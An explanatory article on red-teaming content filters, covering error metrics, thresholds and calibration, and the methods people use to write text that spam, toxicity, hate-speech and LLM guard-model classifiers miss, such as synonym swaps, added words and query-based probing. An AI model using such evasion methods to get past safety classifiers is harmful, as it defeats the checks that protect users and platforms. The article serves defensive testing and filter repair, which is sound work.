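# Red-teaming content filters: how people attack text classifiers to find rare failures, and how far the results can be trusted

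## What a content filter does and why ordinary testing misses its worst failures

A content filter is a program that reads text and decides whether to block it or let it pass. Email services use filters to catch spam, publishers run them on reader comments, and chatbot companies run them on both users' questions and the chatbot's answers. The decision usually comes from a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A filter normally needs only two, forbidden and harmless. Red-teaming a filter means asking people to write forbidden text that it will wrongly let through. Developers do this because a filter can do well on ordinary tests and still miss text that any reader would recognise as forbidden.

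### From labelled examples to a decision

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples rather than following rules written by hand. Developers gather many texts, have people label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Perspective, a tool for scoring "toxic" comments that Google's Jigsaw team had put online by early 2017, was trained this way. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

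What training produces is easiest to see in naive Bayes, a simple method common in early spam filters. Training here is mostly counting: how often does each word turn up in spam, and how often in legitimate mail? In the form that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give it, the score of a message is a sum,

$$\text{score}(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

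where each $x_i$ is one feature of the message, such as whether it contains a particular word. Words more common in spam push the sum up and words more common in legitimate mail pull it down. A standard conversion turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Later classifiers put neural networks in place of the word counts, and these can take word order and context into account, but a single number still comes out at the end.

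A toxicity score of 0.77 is an estimate of how likely the comment is to be toxic, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how severe the toxicity is. A comment can be almost certainly toxic but only mildly so. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (Noever, 2018) makes this point about Perspective.

The operator turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold, and the filter blocks or flags whatever scores above it. Raising the threshold spares more harmless text but lets more forbidden text through. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* mentions an early spam filter with a threshold of 0.999, which is sensible if losing a wanted email is much worse than seeing an unwanted one. Some filters use two thresholds. SpamBayes, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), uses them to sort mail into spam, legitimate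 and "unsure".

### Counting the errors

The filter will make two kinds of error wherever the threshold is set. The invented counts below illustrate both for a filter that has classified 100,000 messages.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

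A miss, or false negative, is forbidden text that the filter lets through. The false negative rate is the share of forbidden text that the filter misses, here 10 in 100, or 10%. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless text that the filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless text that it blocks, here 999 in 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all text that is forbidden, here 0.1%.

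Plain accuracy is close to useless at a base rate like that. This filter gets 99% of its decisions right, and a filter that blocked nothing at all would get 99.9%. Researchers therefore tend to report F1, which ignores the great mass of harmless text correctly let through. It combines precision, the share of blocked text that really is forbidden, with recall, the share of forbidden text that the filter blocks (recall is simply 100% minus the false negative rate). F1 is their harmonic mean,

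$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and it is high only when both are high. In the table recall is 90%, but precision is 90 in 1,089, about 8%, so F1 comes to only 15%.

F1 depends on the base rate, however. If the same filter received 100,000 messages, 10,000 of them forbidden, and both error rates stayed the same, its F1 would rise to 90%. Research datasets usually contain a larger share of forbidden text than real traffic does, which raises F1. Hateful text makes up 54% of the dataset that Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built for *Learning from the Worst*, though hate speech is rare in ordinary online talk. Fawcett reports that the share of spam in research datasets has ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%, and that in one person's mail it varied between 32% and 90% over a month. An F1 measured on one dataset is therefore a poor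 guide to a filter's F1 on a service with a different share of forbidden text.

### Failures that a test set does not contain

Developers usually test a classifier by training it on part of the labelled data and scoring it on the rest. This gives a fair estimate of average performance on text of the same kind. An average is enough for many jobs, such as spam filtering, where a missed message only briefly irritates its reader.

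Some jobs require a stricter standard. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, which reports an experiment with a filter for descriptions of injury, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define high-stakes reliability as doing the normal job well without a single catastrophic failure in use. To apply this standard, someone must specify how to measure performance on the normal job and what kind of failure counts as catastrophic. They assume that people can recognise such a failure when they look closely, but that there is too much text to check it all. Human labellers might get through tens of thousands of texts, while a deployed system might handle hundreds of millions. Testing can therefore miss failures that are very rare or that occur only in text unlike the test data, including text written to defeat the filter.

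The ten misses in the table are one message in ten thousand, so a tester who draws 1,000 messages at random has about a 90% chance of drawing none of them. If only one of the ten is egregious, meaning a plain case that any reader would see at once, even a random sample of 10,000 messages has about a 90% chance of not containing one. At that rate, a service handling ten million messages a day would let through about a hundred such cases.

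Because forbidden text is rare, researchers often use keyword searches to find examples. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this can badly skew what a dataset covers. Hate that uses none of the keywords will be scarce in both the training and test data, so the classifier may never learn to detect it and its test score will not drop. This may partly explain why classifiers did better on benchmarks than in practice. The best reported F1 on one well-known hate-speech benchmark rose from 74% in 2016 to 93% in 2018, yet in 2020 Vidgen and colleagues still judged that errors often made such models unsuitable for moderating online content.

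A bigger sample of ordinary text (text from normal use, with nobody trying to defeat the filter) does not reveal the other sort of hidden failure, so somebody has to look for it. In 2019 Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and got an F1 of 83.4% for the offensive class on held-out comments, with precision of 85.3% and recall of 81.5%. They then asked crowdworkers, people who take on small paid tasks online, to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and saw the verdict after every message. The average score was 4.56 out of 5. Of all the single messages that workers sent, 74.3% got past the classifier, compared with 18.5% of the offensive comments in the held-out set.

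Some of that drop came from the change in text rather than from the attacks. The workers were writing for a different setting from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and under a different definition of "offensive", which covered anything not acceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Dinan and colleagues also asked workers to write offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and on a test set built from those messages the F1 was already down to 68.1%. But unlike random sampling, the attacks made use of feedback, because the workers could try something else after each refusal.

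### From spam to hate speech

Spammers learned to exploit the failures of text filters long before researchers named the practice. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) dates an automatic filter for hostile email to 1997 and early machine-learned spam filters to 1998. The spam filters worked well at first, but then spammers began rewriting their messages to get through. Developers adjusted the filters, and the spammers rewrote their messages again.

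Dalvi and colleagues modeled this contest as a formal game. Their spammer knows a message's naive Bayes score and how far it is above the threshold. Each change lowers the score but has a cost, if only because a message altered too much no longer sells anything. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In their experiments, a classifier that anticipated these changes did far better than one that did not. However, the model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

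Their more lasting point is that a test on last month's mail cannot show how spammers will respond to the filter. Spam changes all the time for reasons unrelated to filters, as scams and products come and go. But the changes an adversary makes depend on the classifier itself, so deploying the filter alters the text it will have to classify.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the start of research on such attacks to this work on spam in 2004, and describes the belief that it began in 2014 as a common mistake. Abuse filters had the same weakness. Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that small changes to the text could lower Perspective's toxicity scores for phrases from between 79% and 91% to 20% or less, while leaving the insult plain to any reader. In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech models from earlier papers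 and found all of them vulnerable to simple automated changes.

Gröndahl and colleagues also found failures without any attack, by testing six of the models, each trained on one collection of text, on three other collections. On text from their own source, the models had F1 scores between 70% and 86% (averaged over the hateful and harmless classes). On text from elsewhere, none scored above 51%. When the researchers retrained the different designs on the same collection, all performed about equally well, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the design. The models seem to have learned largely vocabulary. Perspective also reacted to vocabulary, in its case by overrating harmless text: adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its toxicity score from 2% to 77%.

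The models in those papers relied on short runs of characters or words, or on fairly small neural networks. Language models first trained on a large amount of general text have since replaced them, and developers use these in two ways. They can fine-tune one, continuing its training on labelled examples until it works as a classifier, as Dinan and colleagues did with BERT, Vidgen and colleagues with its successor RoBERTa, and Ziegler and colleagues with the later DeBERTa. Or they can prompt a general-purpose model with instructions, and perhaps a few examples, and use it to classify text, as Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) did with GPT-3 in *Critical Perspectives* to compare it with Perspective. The newer designs handle context better, but the classifier that crowdworkers beat so easily in 2019 was a BERT model. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that, when work on that paper began,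 Perspective had not significantly improved since the 2017 attack.

### Attacking a filter to repair it, and attacking it to measure it

Attackers look for adversarial examples, which are texts written or altered on purpose so that the filter misjudges them but a person would not. Adversarial training means training the model on such examples with the correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts it among the most promising defences, but notes that it can reduce accuracy and that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks later broke. Hosseini and colleagues doubted from the start how much it could help with text, since no training set will contain every variant of every word.

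Red-teaming is the search for such failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams look for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the searchers may be subject experts, crowdworkers or automated tools, including other language models, and that companies often keep the details of their methods private.

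Developers use the results for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to repair the filter by adding the misses to its training data. For this purpose, the misses need to be numerous and varied, but it matters little how long the attackers took to find them or how much help they had.

The number of misses attackers find depends on their skill, tools and working time as well as on the filter. "Attackers found 50 misses" could describe a strong filter that a hundred experts attacked for a month, or a weak one that two people tried briefly. To compare two filters, or one filter before and after retraining, a tester has to keep those conditions roughly equal. The tester also needs fresh attacks. A filter fails on every miss collected against it because those texts were selected for fooling it (Dinan and colleagues' tables show an F1 of exactly zero in those places), and once it has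 trained on them, getting them right proves very little. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected one set of attacks for training and then had contractors attack the finished classifiers again.

Even a careful measurement of this kind does not give the false negative rate in ordinary use, because attackers search where they expect the filter to fail and keep going until it does. The 74.3% in the 2019 study measures how easily people who were trying could get past that classifier. Estimating how often it would miss offensive messages from people who weren't trying to evade it requires a sample of ordinary text.

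## Before the test: defining the failure, the attacker and the cost of each error

Before attackers start writing, testers need to decide what is forbidden, which determines what counts as a miss, and what attackers can see and try, which affects how many misses they find. Testers also need to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because the right threshold depends on it.

### What counts as a miss

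"No violent text" is too vague to test against. If two people disagree about whether a sentence about a character falling downstairs is violent, nobody can say whether the filter was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues gave the labellers for their injury filter a much narrower rule. The filter judged one new sentence at the end of a short story excerpt. The sentence was forbidden if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than the excerpt had suggested. The injury had to start by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, and a separate document covered edge cases.

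Each part of that rule could have been different. It probably permits a sentence that stops with an arrow still in the air, but a rule that included injuries about to happen would forbid that sentence. The same filter can pass a test under one rule and fail under the other.

The rule also has to specify how much context counts. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes ads that look harmless on their own but covertly direct people to illegal material elsewhere. If the rule covers only the words of the ad, a filter that passes such an ad has made no error, though the platform still carried an ad for abuse material. Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, raises a similar problem, because the conversation may be alarming even if each message is innocent on its own.

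Some texts will remain unclear under any rule. Ziegler and colleagues let labellers answer "Unsure" and treated those texts as injurious in training, because they wanted a cautious filter. That makes sense for training, but in a measurement it would count as misses some texts that many people would have let through. Reporting the unclear cases separately avoids this.

Unclear cases are also much more common among attacks than in ordinary text. When two people labelled each test text, they disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary ones and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. This is one reason to have someone other than the attacker check each claimed miss. Ziegler and colleagues had two other contractors check each text from the final attacks, with a third to break ties.

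The tester must then choose between counting every miss and counting only egregious ones. Counting every miss produces more data and depends less on opinion. But the contractors in the injury experiment tended to submit borderline texts, especially against the stronger classifiers, while the researchers wrote more egregious ones with the same tool. A count of all misses could therefore reflect how the classifier handles borderline texts more than how often it fails seriously.

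Counting only egregious misses reflects the harm more closely, but it leaves fewer cases and requires somebody to rate severity. Ziegler and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 that combined how bad the injury was with how likely it was. One researcher rated ten texts per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, which is enough for only a rough comparison. Rating every confirmed miss and reporting both the total and the number of egregious ones takes little extra work. The tester should fix the scale in advance, or they will be tempted to call embarrassing misses borderline afterwards.

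Misses of equal severity can need different responses. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) divides online child sexual abuse into seven "harm archetypes". Two teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures and an offender who blackmails a child may both produce illegal images, but Levy and Robinson argue that the teenagers' case must lead to a very different outcome. A single "forbidden" label hides that difference, so anyone testing a filter for this material would do better to count misses by type.

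### What the attacker knows and risks

In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the first formal description of an attacker on a classifier, the spammer looks for the cheapest disguise that gets a message through. Written out, that means solving

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{score}(x)-\text{score}(x') \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

where $x$ is the original message, $x'$ the altered one, $W(x,x')$ the total cost of the changes and $\text{gap}(x)$ the amount by which the original score exceeds the threshold. The disguise pays if $W(x,x')$ is less than $\Delta U$, the difference between what a delivered message and a blocked one are worth to the spammer.

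Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on a collection with 481 spam messages. A delivered message was worth 20 to the spammer and each changed word cost 1, so the spammer could make up to 20 changes without a net loss. The false negative rate of an ordinary naive Bayes filter depended on what the spammer was allowed to do. The filter missed 94 messages (20%) when nobody altered anything, 408 (85%) when the spammer could replace words with synonyms, and all 481 when the spammer could add any words. A classifier designed around the spammer's best strategy missed 164 against synonyms and 93 against added words, but it had the advantage of being built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs.

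The spammer faced no penalty for a blocked message in these experiments. The general version of the game includes one, but the spammer sends every message regardless, so the penalty makes $\Delta U$ larger and disguise more worthwhile. Penalties deter only people who have the option of not attacking. Dritsoula (2017) models an attacker closer to this kind, who weighs the benefit of attacks against the penalty for being detected.

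Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers almost never know the classifier perfectly. Their attacker can send messages to the filter and see only whether each one is blocked. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and an ideal message $x^a$, such as the most persuasive sales pitch. Any other message $x$ has a cost that grows with its distance from the ideal,

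$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. The attacker wants the cheapest message that passes, or one nearly as cheap, without needing an impractical number of tries.

Lowd and Meek proved that this is possible against a simple but widely used class of filters, which includes naive Bayes. If all word changes count equally, the attacker can always find a passing message with no more than twice the minimum number of changes. They simulated the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack never got started. In the rest, the attacker typically changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and in the worst case 50% more. The median number of messages sent ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending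 on the filter and on how many words the attacker considered.

Sending 261,000 messages at one per second takes three days. That is feasible with a private test account, but not for someone who loses their account after fifty blocked messages. Lowd and Meek counted the tries but included no penalty for making them, and they noted that a more specialised attack would need far fewer. A limit on attempts is therefore part of a filter's defences, and a test that ignores it may make the filter look weaker than it is in use. The limit matters even for unskilled attackers, since a small chance of success on each try adds up over many tries.

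Human attackers also do better with more feedback. Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers saw only the verdict of the offensive-language classifier they were attacking, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' contractors watched the score change as they edited. Writers learn very little from most failed attempts if they see only a verdict, but a live score lets them tell that an edit helped even if the text is still blocked.

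Showing attackers the filter's score makes sense when the aim is to repair the filter, because they will find more misses per hour. To estimate how long the filter would withstand its real users, testers should see what those users see. A filter that withstands attackers with extra information should also withstand equally skilled attackers without it, but real attackers may be more skilled or more patient.

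Hired testers cannot easily reproduce the stakes for real offenders. A contractor who fails loses a few minutes. Meta reports child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. It also disables the accounts of people who share the material maliciously and looks for those who return under new accounts. An offender who gets caught may go to prison, which should discourage casual experiments. But offenders want the result far more than a contractor does, and Meta describes them as moving between platforms and changing tactics to evade detection. A test with contractors cannot show which effect is stronger.

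Some attackers want to cause a false alarm instead of a miss. Levy and Robinson consider someone who sends a target harmless images designed to trigger an abuse-image detector, so that the target is investigated. They think the independent checks before a police referral would prevent this. A text filter that suspends accounts automatically has no such checks, so its testers should also try to cause false alarms.

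### Putting a price on each error

Suppose that a text has probability $p$ of being forbidden, that a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a miss $C_{FN}$, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the text does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)C_{FP}$. Letting it through does harm only if it is forbidden, so the expected cost of that is $pC_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

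$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The early spam filter's threshold of 0.999 suits an operator who thinks losing a wanted email is 999 times as bad as letting one spam message through.

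Only the ratio of the costs matters, and they need not be in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. But the costs are easy to measure inconsistently. If people review every blocked text, handling the correctly blocked texts takes time too, so $C_{FN}$ should be the harm of a miss minus the cost of handling a correctly blocked text.

The harm from a miss also depends on where the text appears. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports a watchdog's finding that those ads reached more than 29,000 people, or nearly a hundred per ad. The ads were images and videos, but text missed by a filter in an ad would spread the same way, while text missed in a private message might reach only one person.

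The formula works only if $p$ is a real probability. A filter is calibrated if its scores match the frequencies, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are in fact forbidden. Many filters are not. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models that screen what users send to a chatbot and what it answers. They sorted each model's predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

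$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

which is the average gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right, weighted by the size of each group. An error above 10% usually counts as poor. The best model averaged 14.4% on users' messages, and most of the models put the bulk of their predictions at 90% confidence or more. On messages written to get past a chatbot's safeguards, the same model had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. It was good at sorting those messages, but its scores would have been a bad guide to the threshold.

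Even a calibrated score becomes wrong when the base rate changes. If a filter is trained on equal numbers of forbidden and harmless texts, a calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a text is forbidden. On a service where only 1 text in 100,000 is forbidden, the odds are about 100,000 times lower, so the same score means a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000. Elkan proved a general correction of this kind, which assumes that only the proportions have changed and that each class of text looks the same as before. Attackers break that assumption by changing what the forbidden text looks like.

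Developers can partly correct a filter's probabilities after training. Liu and colleagues got better calibration from temperature scaling, which makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on labelled data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a method that avoids probabilities by trying many thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This requires only that the filter usually ranks forbidden text above harmless text. When forbidden text is very rare, though, the labelled sample must be enormous to include enough of it.

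### Ten million messages a day

A hypothetical platform carries 10 million messages a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100 messages, are forbidden. The filter catches 90 of them and sends everything it flags to human reviewers, who each review for seven hours a day and spend 30 seconds on each message.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True finds a day | Flagged messages per true find | Reviewers needed |
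|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 112 | 12 |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 90 | 27,800 | about 3,000 |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the flagged messages are harmless. The work is still manageable, since each reviewer sees seven or eight harmful messages a day. At a false positive rate of 25%, a reviewer would see one about every 33 working days, and might well stop looking carefully long before then.

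If the platform acted without review, even the better filter would wrongly accuse users about 10,000 times a day. The harm depends on what each accusation leads to. Levy and Robinson suggest a language model on the user's device that warns a possible grooming victim and encourages them to report the conversation. A mistaken warning is much less serious than a mistaken report to the police, although Levy and Robinson note that its effect on the relationship between the two people needs more research. A platform can therefore justify a lower threshold for warnings than for suspensions.

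Even when misses are much worse than false alarms, setting the threshold too low can make a filter worse than having none. Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The 0.1% filter's ten misses and 10,000 false alarms a day are then as bad as 110,000 false alarms. Having no filter is as bad as 1 million, because all 100 forbidden messages get through. The 25% filter produces 2.5 million false alarms, so it is worse than no filter even if its lower threshold lets it catch all 100 forbidden messages.

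Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 25% would catch at most ten more cases a day and add nearly 2.5 million false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 249,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The injury experiment could accept a false positive rate of about 25%, with thresholds near 0.002, because a false alarm only meant that a language model had to write another sentence.

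The people who choose the threshold may not bear the consequences of both errors. Arab 48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026) reports that a US investigator of child exploitation told a New Mexico court that Meta's many reports were often useless. Meta sent 13.8 million of the 20.5 million reports that NCMEC received in 2024, and NCMEC cannot withhold unusable ones from the police. Some officers suspected that companies were reporting more because a new US law had widened their duties and raised the penalties. Meta replied that the Justice Department had praised its quick cooperation, which had helped lead to arrests. If the officers are right, the law made a miss worse for the companies while the police had to deal with the false alarms, and the formula predicts that companies in that position will set the threshold too low.

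Scanning fewer people can also reduce false alarms. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, published in Internet Policy Review, makes this point about "Chat Control", the nickname for a proposed EU law on scanning private messages. Scanning everyone keeps the base rate of forbidden messages low, so most of what a filter flags is harmless. The base rate should be higher in a group chosen on suspicion.

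Scientists who opposed the proposal warned that scanning a single app's messages in the EU would produce millions of errors a day. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked what that estimate was based on. It also pointed out that people had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, a tool that detects copies of known abuse images, and that it had never come true. PhotoDNA is a weak comparison for a text filter, because recognising a copy is much easier than judging new text. But the question was fair, because the number of errors depends on the false positive rate. A million false alarms a day would take a billion messages at a rate of 0.1%, and a hundred billion at 0.001%. The scientists themselves complained in their letter that nobody had openly evaluated the technology.

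## Running rounds of attack, labelling and retraining

Once testers have settled what counts as a miss, attackers write texts to try to fool the filter, using an interface that shows its verdict on each attempt. The testers keep the texts that fool it, ask other people to confirm the labels, and set aside some of the confirmed texts for testing. Developers retrain the filter on the rest, along with texts from earlier rounds, and the attackers begin again on the new version. Dinan and colleagues ran three such rounds on their offensive-language classifier in 2019, under the name "build it, break it, fix it". Later projects on hate speech followed the same plan but changed many details, sometimes because an earlier round had gone wrong.

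### Choosing the attackers and what they see

Dinan and colleagues gave crowdworkers a one-line definition of "offensive". Hate speech needs a more detailed rule, so Vidgen and colleagues hired 20 annotators at £16 an hour and gave them a half-day of training, individual sessions and daily meetings. But a project can train and support only a few people this way, and a filter trained on a few people's writing may learn their habits.

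Language models can write attacks too. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), one model writes texts to fool a moderation classifier for Singapore, a second uses the classifier's verdicts to give the first feedback for its next attempt, and people validate the results. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that people are often still the most effective attackers, especially against defences that change.

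Vidgen and colleagues ran their rounds on a web platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Dynabench*. An attacker types a text, sees the model's verdict and probability almost at once, and can look up which words influenced the verdict most. Speed matters because attackers learn by trying variations. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, picked a fairly small model for their German hate-speech filter partly so that it would return verdicts quickly.

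People who write attacks from scratch soon run out of ideas, so some studies give them a starting point. Dinan and colleagues gave workers a topic, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, half the time. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues handed out a list of 22 known weak points, 10 for hateful text and 12 for harmless text. Kiela and colleagues studied a different task, judging whether a review is positive or negative, and found that reviews made by editing a real one were more varied than reviews written from scratch.

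Goldzycher and colleagues changed the method in every round. In the first, annotators wrote freely, and in the second they checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English attacks. In the third, the researchers ran the filter over a million sentences from German newspapers, which rarely print hate speech, and it flagged 8,056. Annotators checked 3,227 of those, and all but 48 were harmless. This is an easy way to collect false alarms. Finding misses the same way would require a source in which nearly everything was forbidden, and few such sources exist.

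In the fourth round, annotators altered difficult texts from earlier rounds so that the correct label changed. To compare the methods, the researchers retrained the filter with 800 examples from each round in turn, and then with 800 drawn from all four. Rounds of handwritten examples helped more than the others, but the mixture gave the most consistent improvement.

### Keeping and checking the finds

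Dinan and colleagues accepted only offensive messages that the classifier marked as safe. From round 2, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. This rule excluded messages that exploited only new weaknesses created by retraining. Such weaknesses seem to have been rare, since fewer than 1% of messages fooled the retrained classifier but not the original. However, workers scored nothing for those messages, so they had no reason to look for them.

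Vidgen and colleagues also kept failed attempts to fool the model. Their annotators wrote both hateful text that looked harmless and harmless text that looked hateful. From round 2 onwards, half of the entries were copies of other entries, changed just enough to reverse the label. For example, an annotator might change the target of a verbal attack from an ethnic group to the local council. The two texts share nearly all their words, so the model cannot classify both correctly from the angry words alone.

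Rewarding people for fooling a model has side effects. During round 2, Vidgen and colleagues noticed that annotators were reusing templates, writing the same sentence with a different group in it each time. The annotators explained that they wanted to cover many groups and to make the most of each weakness they found. Templates raised their success rate but taught the model little, because it can easily learn a single sentence pattern. The researchers banned templates. They also had to remind annotators to be realistic, because some had written implausible sentences to match their assigned weak point.

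Someone other than the attacker then has to confirm the label. If an attacker calls a text hateful and the filter disagrees, the filter may be right, in which case retraining on that text would teach it a mistake. Dinan and colleagues had two workers review each harmless message but do not report a second check of each attack. In Vidgen and colleagues' first round, a second annotator checked each entry. Experts reviewed the 1,011 entries marked incorrect and threw out 385. In later rounds, three to five people checked each newly written entry that had fooled the model.

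Vidgen and colleagues measured how well the checkers agreed with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if people labelled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random labelling gives 0. Alpha was 0.815 in round 2 but only 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, so by the end checkers disagreed about half as much as chance would produce. (The measure is strict, because it counts an entry as disputed if a checker found it unrealistic or disagreed only about the type of hate.) In those two rounds the annotators were taking their inspiration from real hate sites, and more of their entries expressed hostility indirectly. More realistic attacks may therefore come with less certain labels.

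Disagreements can also expose gaps in the labelling guidelines. Many of the 208 disputes in Goldzycher and colleagues' first round came from three points the guidelines had left open, one of which was whether migrants from countries such as France or the United States counted as a protected group. The researchers settled all three and corrected the existing labels. Later, an expert rejected 40 of the 87 newspaper sentences that annotators had marked as hateful, and a single annotator accounted for these disputes. Testers can spot such a pattern only if they record who wrote and who checked each text.

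### Splitting the finds and retraining

Developers usually put about 80% of a round's texts into training and divide the rest between a development set, for choosing settings, and a test set. Splitting the texts at random can inflate test results, because the model may partly learn how particular annotators write. Vidgen and colleagues found this in round 2. Their model did well on the test set when every annotator's work appeared in both training and test data, but its performance dropped substantially when they kept some annotators' work out of training. They then rebuilt their test sets so that about half of each came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

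The old data also far outnumber the new texts. Vidgen and colleagues began with 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets, and each round added only about 10,000. They tried repeating the new texts different numbers of times and kept the number that gave the best score on the newest development set. They therefore included round 1 five times and round 2 a hundred times, so the roughly 8,000 training texts from round 2 became about 800,000, well over the size of the original collection.

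Training on attacks alone is risky. Kiela and colleagues cite a study in which it made question-answering models worse at ordinary questions, while training on a mixture of attacks and ordinary questions preserved their performance. They also warn that a model can forget how to handle old attacks as it learns new ones, so that progress goes in circles. They recommend testing each new version on the data from every round so far and on any good fixed test set, perhaps giving the latest round more weight.

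### Three rounds with crowdworkers

Each of Dinan and colleagues' three rounds produced 1,000 successful attacks. The workers' average score, out of 5, fell from 4.56 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The share of messages that succeeded fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then 18.3%, so workers in round 3 needed five or six messages for each success.

This fall came from retraining, rather than from workers becoming tired or careless. Every message also went through the original classifier, and in round 3 about 83% of messages fooled it, more than in round 1. The retrained classifier caught most of those. Any tester who keeps the old version of a filter can run the same comparison with little extra work.

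The attacks also changed. Only 1.2% of the round 3 attacks contained a word from a standard list of obscenities, compared with 18.2% of offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat. Annotators also compared 100 round 1 attacks with 100 of those ordinary messages. They found figurative language in 19% of the attacks and 11% of the ordinary messages, and judged that 14% of the attacks required knowledge of the world, compared with 8% of the ordinary messages.

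Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 ordinary offensive messages and trained a separate classifier on them, to test whether attacks make better training data than ordinary messages. The table gives each classifier's F1 for the offensive class.

| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained on ordinary offensive messages | Retrained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4% | 82.1% | 78.0% |
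| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| Attacks from round 1 | 0% | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Attacks from round 2 | 0% | 31.8% | 62.1% |
| Attacks from round 3 | 0% | 13.7% | 59.9% |
| All attacks | 0% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

On all attacks together, the attack-trained classifier scored 67.6% and the one trained on the same amount of ordinary offensive text scored 41.8%. The gap was widest on the round 3 attacks, which suggests that extra ordinary examples do little against attackers who have already used up the easy tricks. The attack-trained classifier had the advantage of training on other attacks from the same three rounds, but it still caught only 50 of the 100 held-out attacks from round 3.

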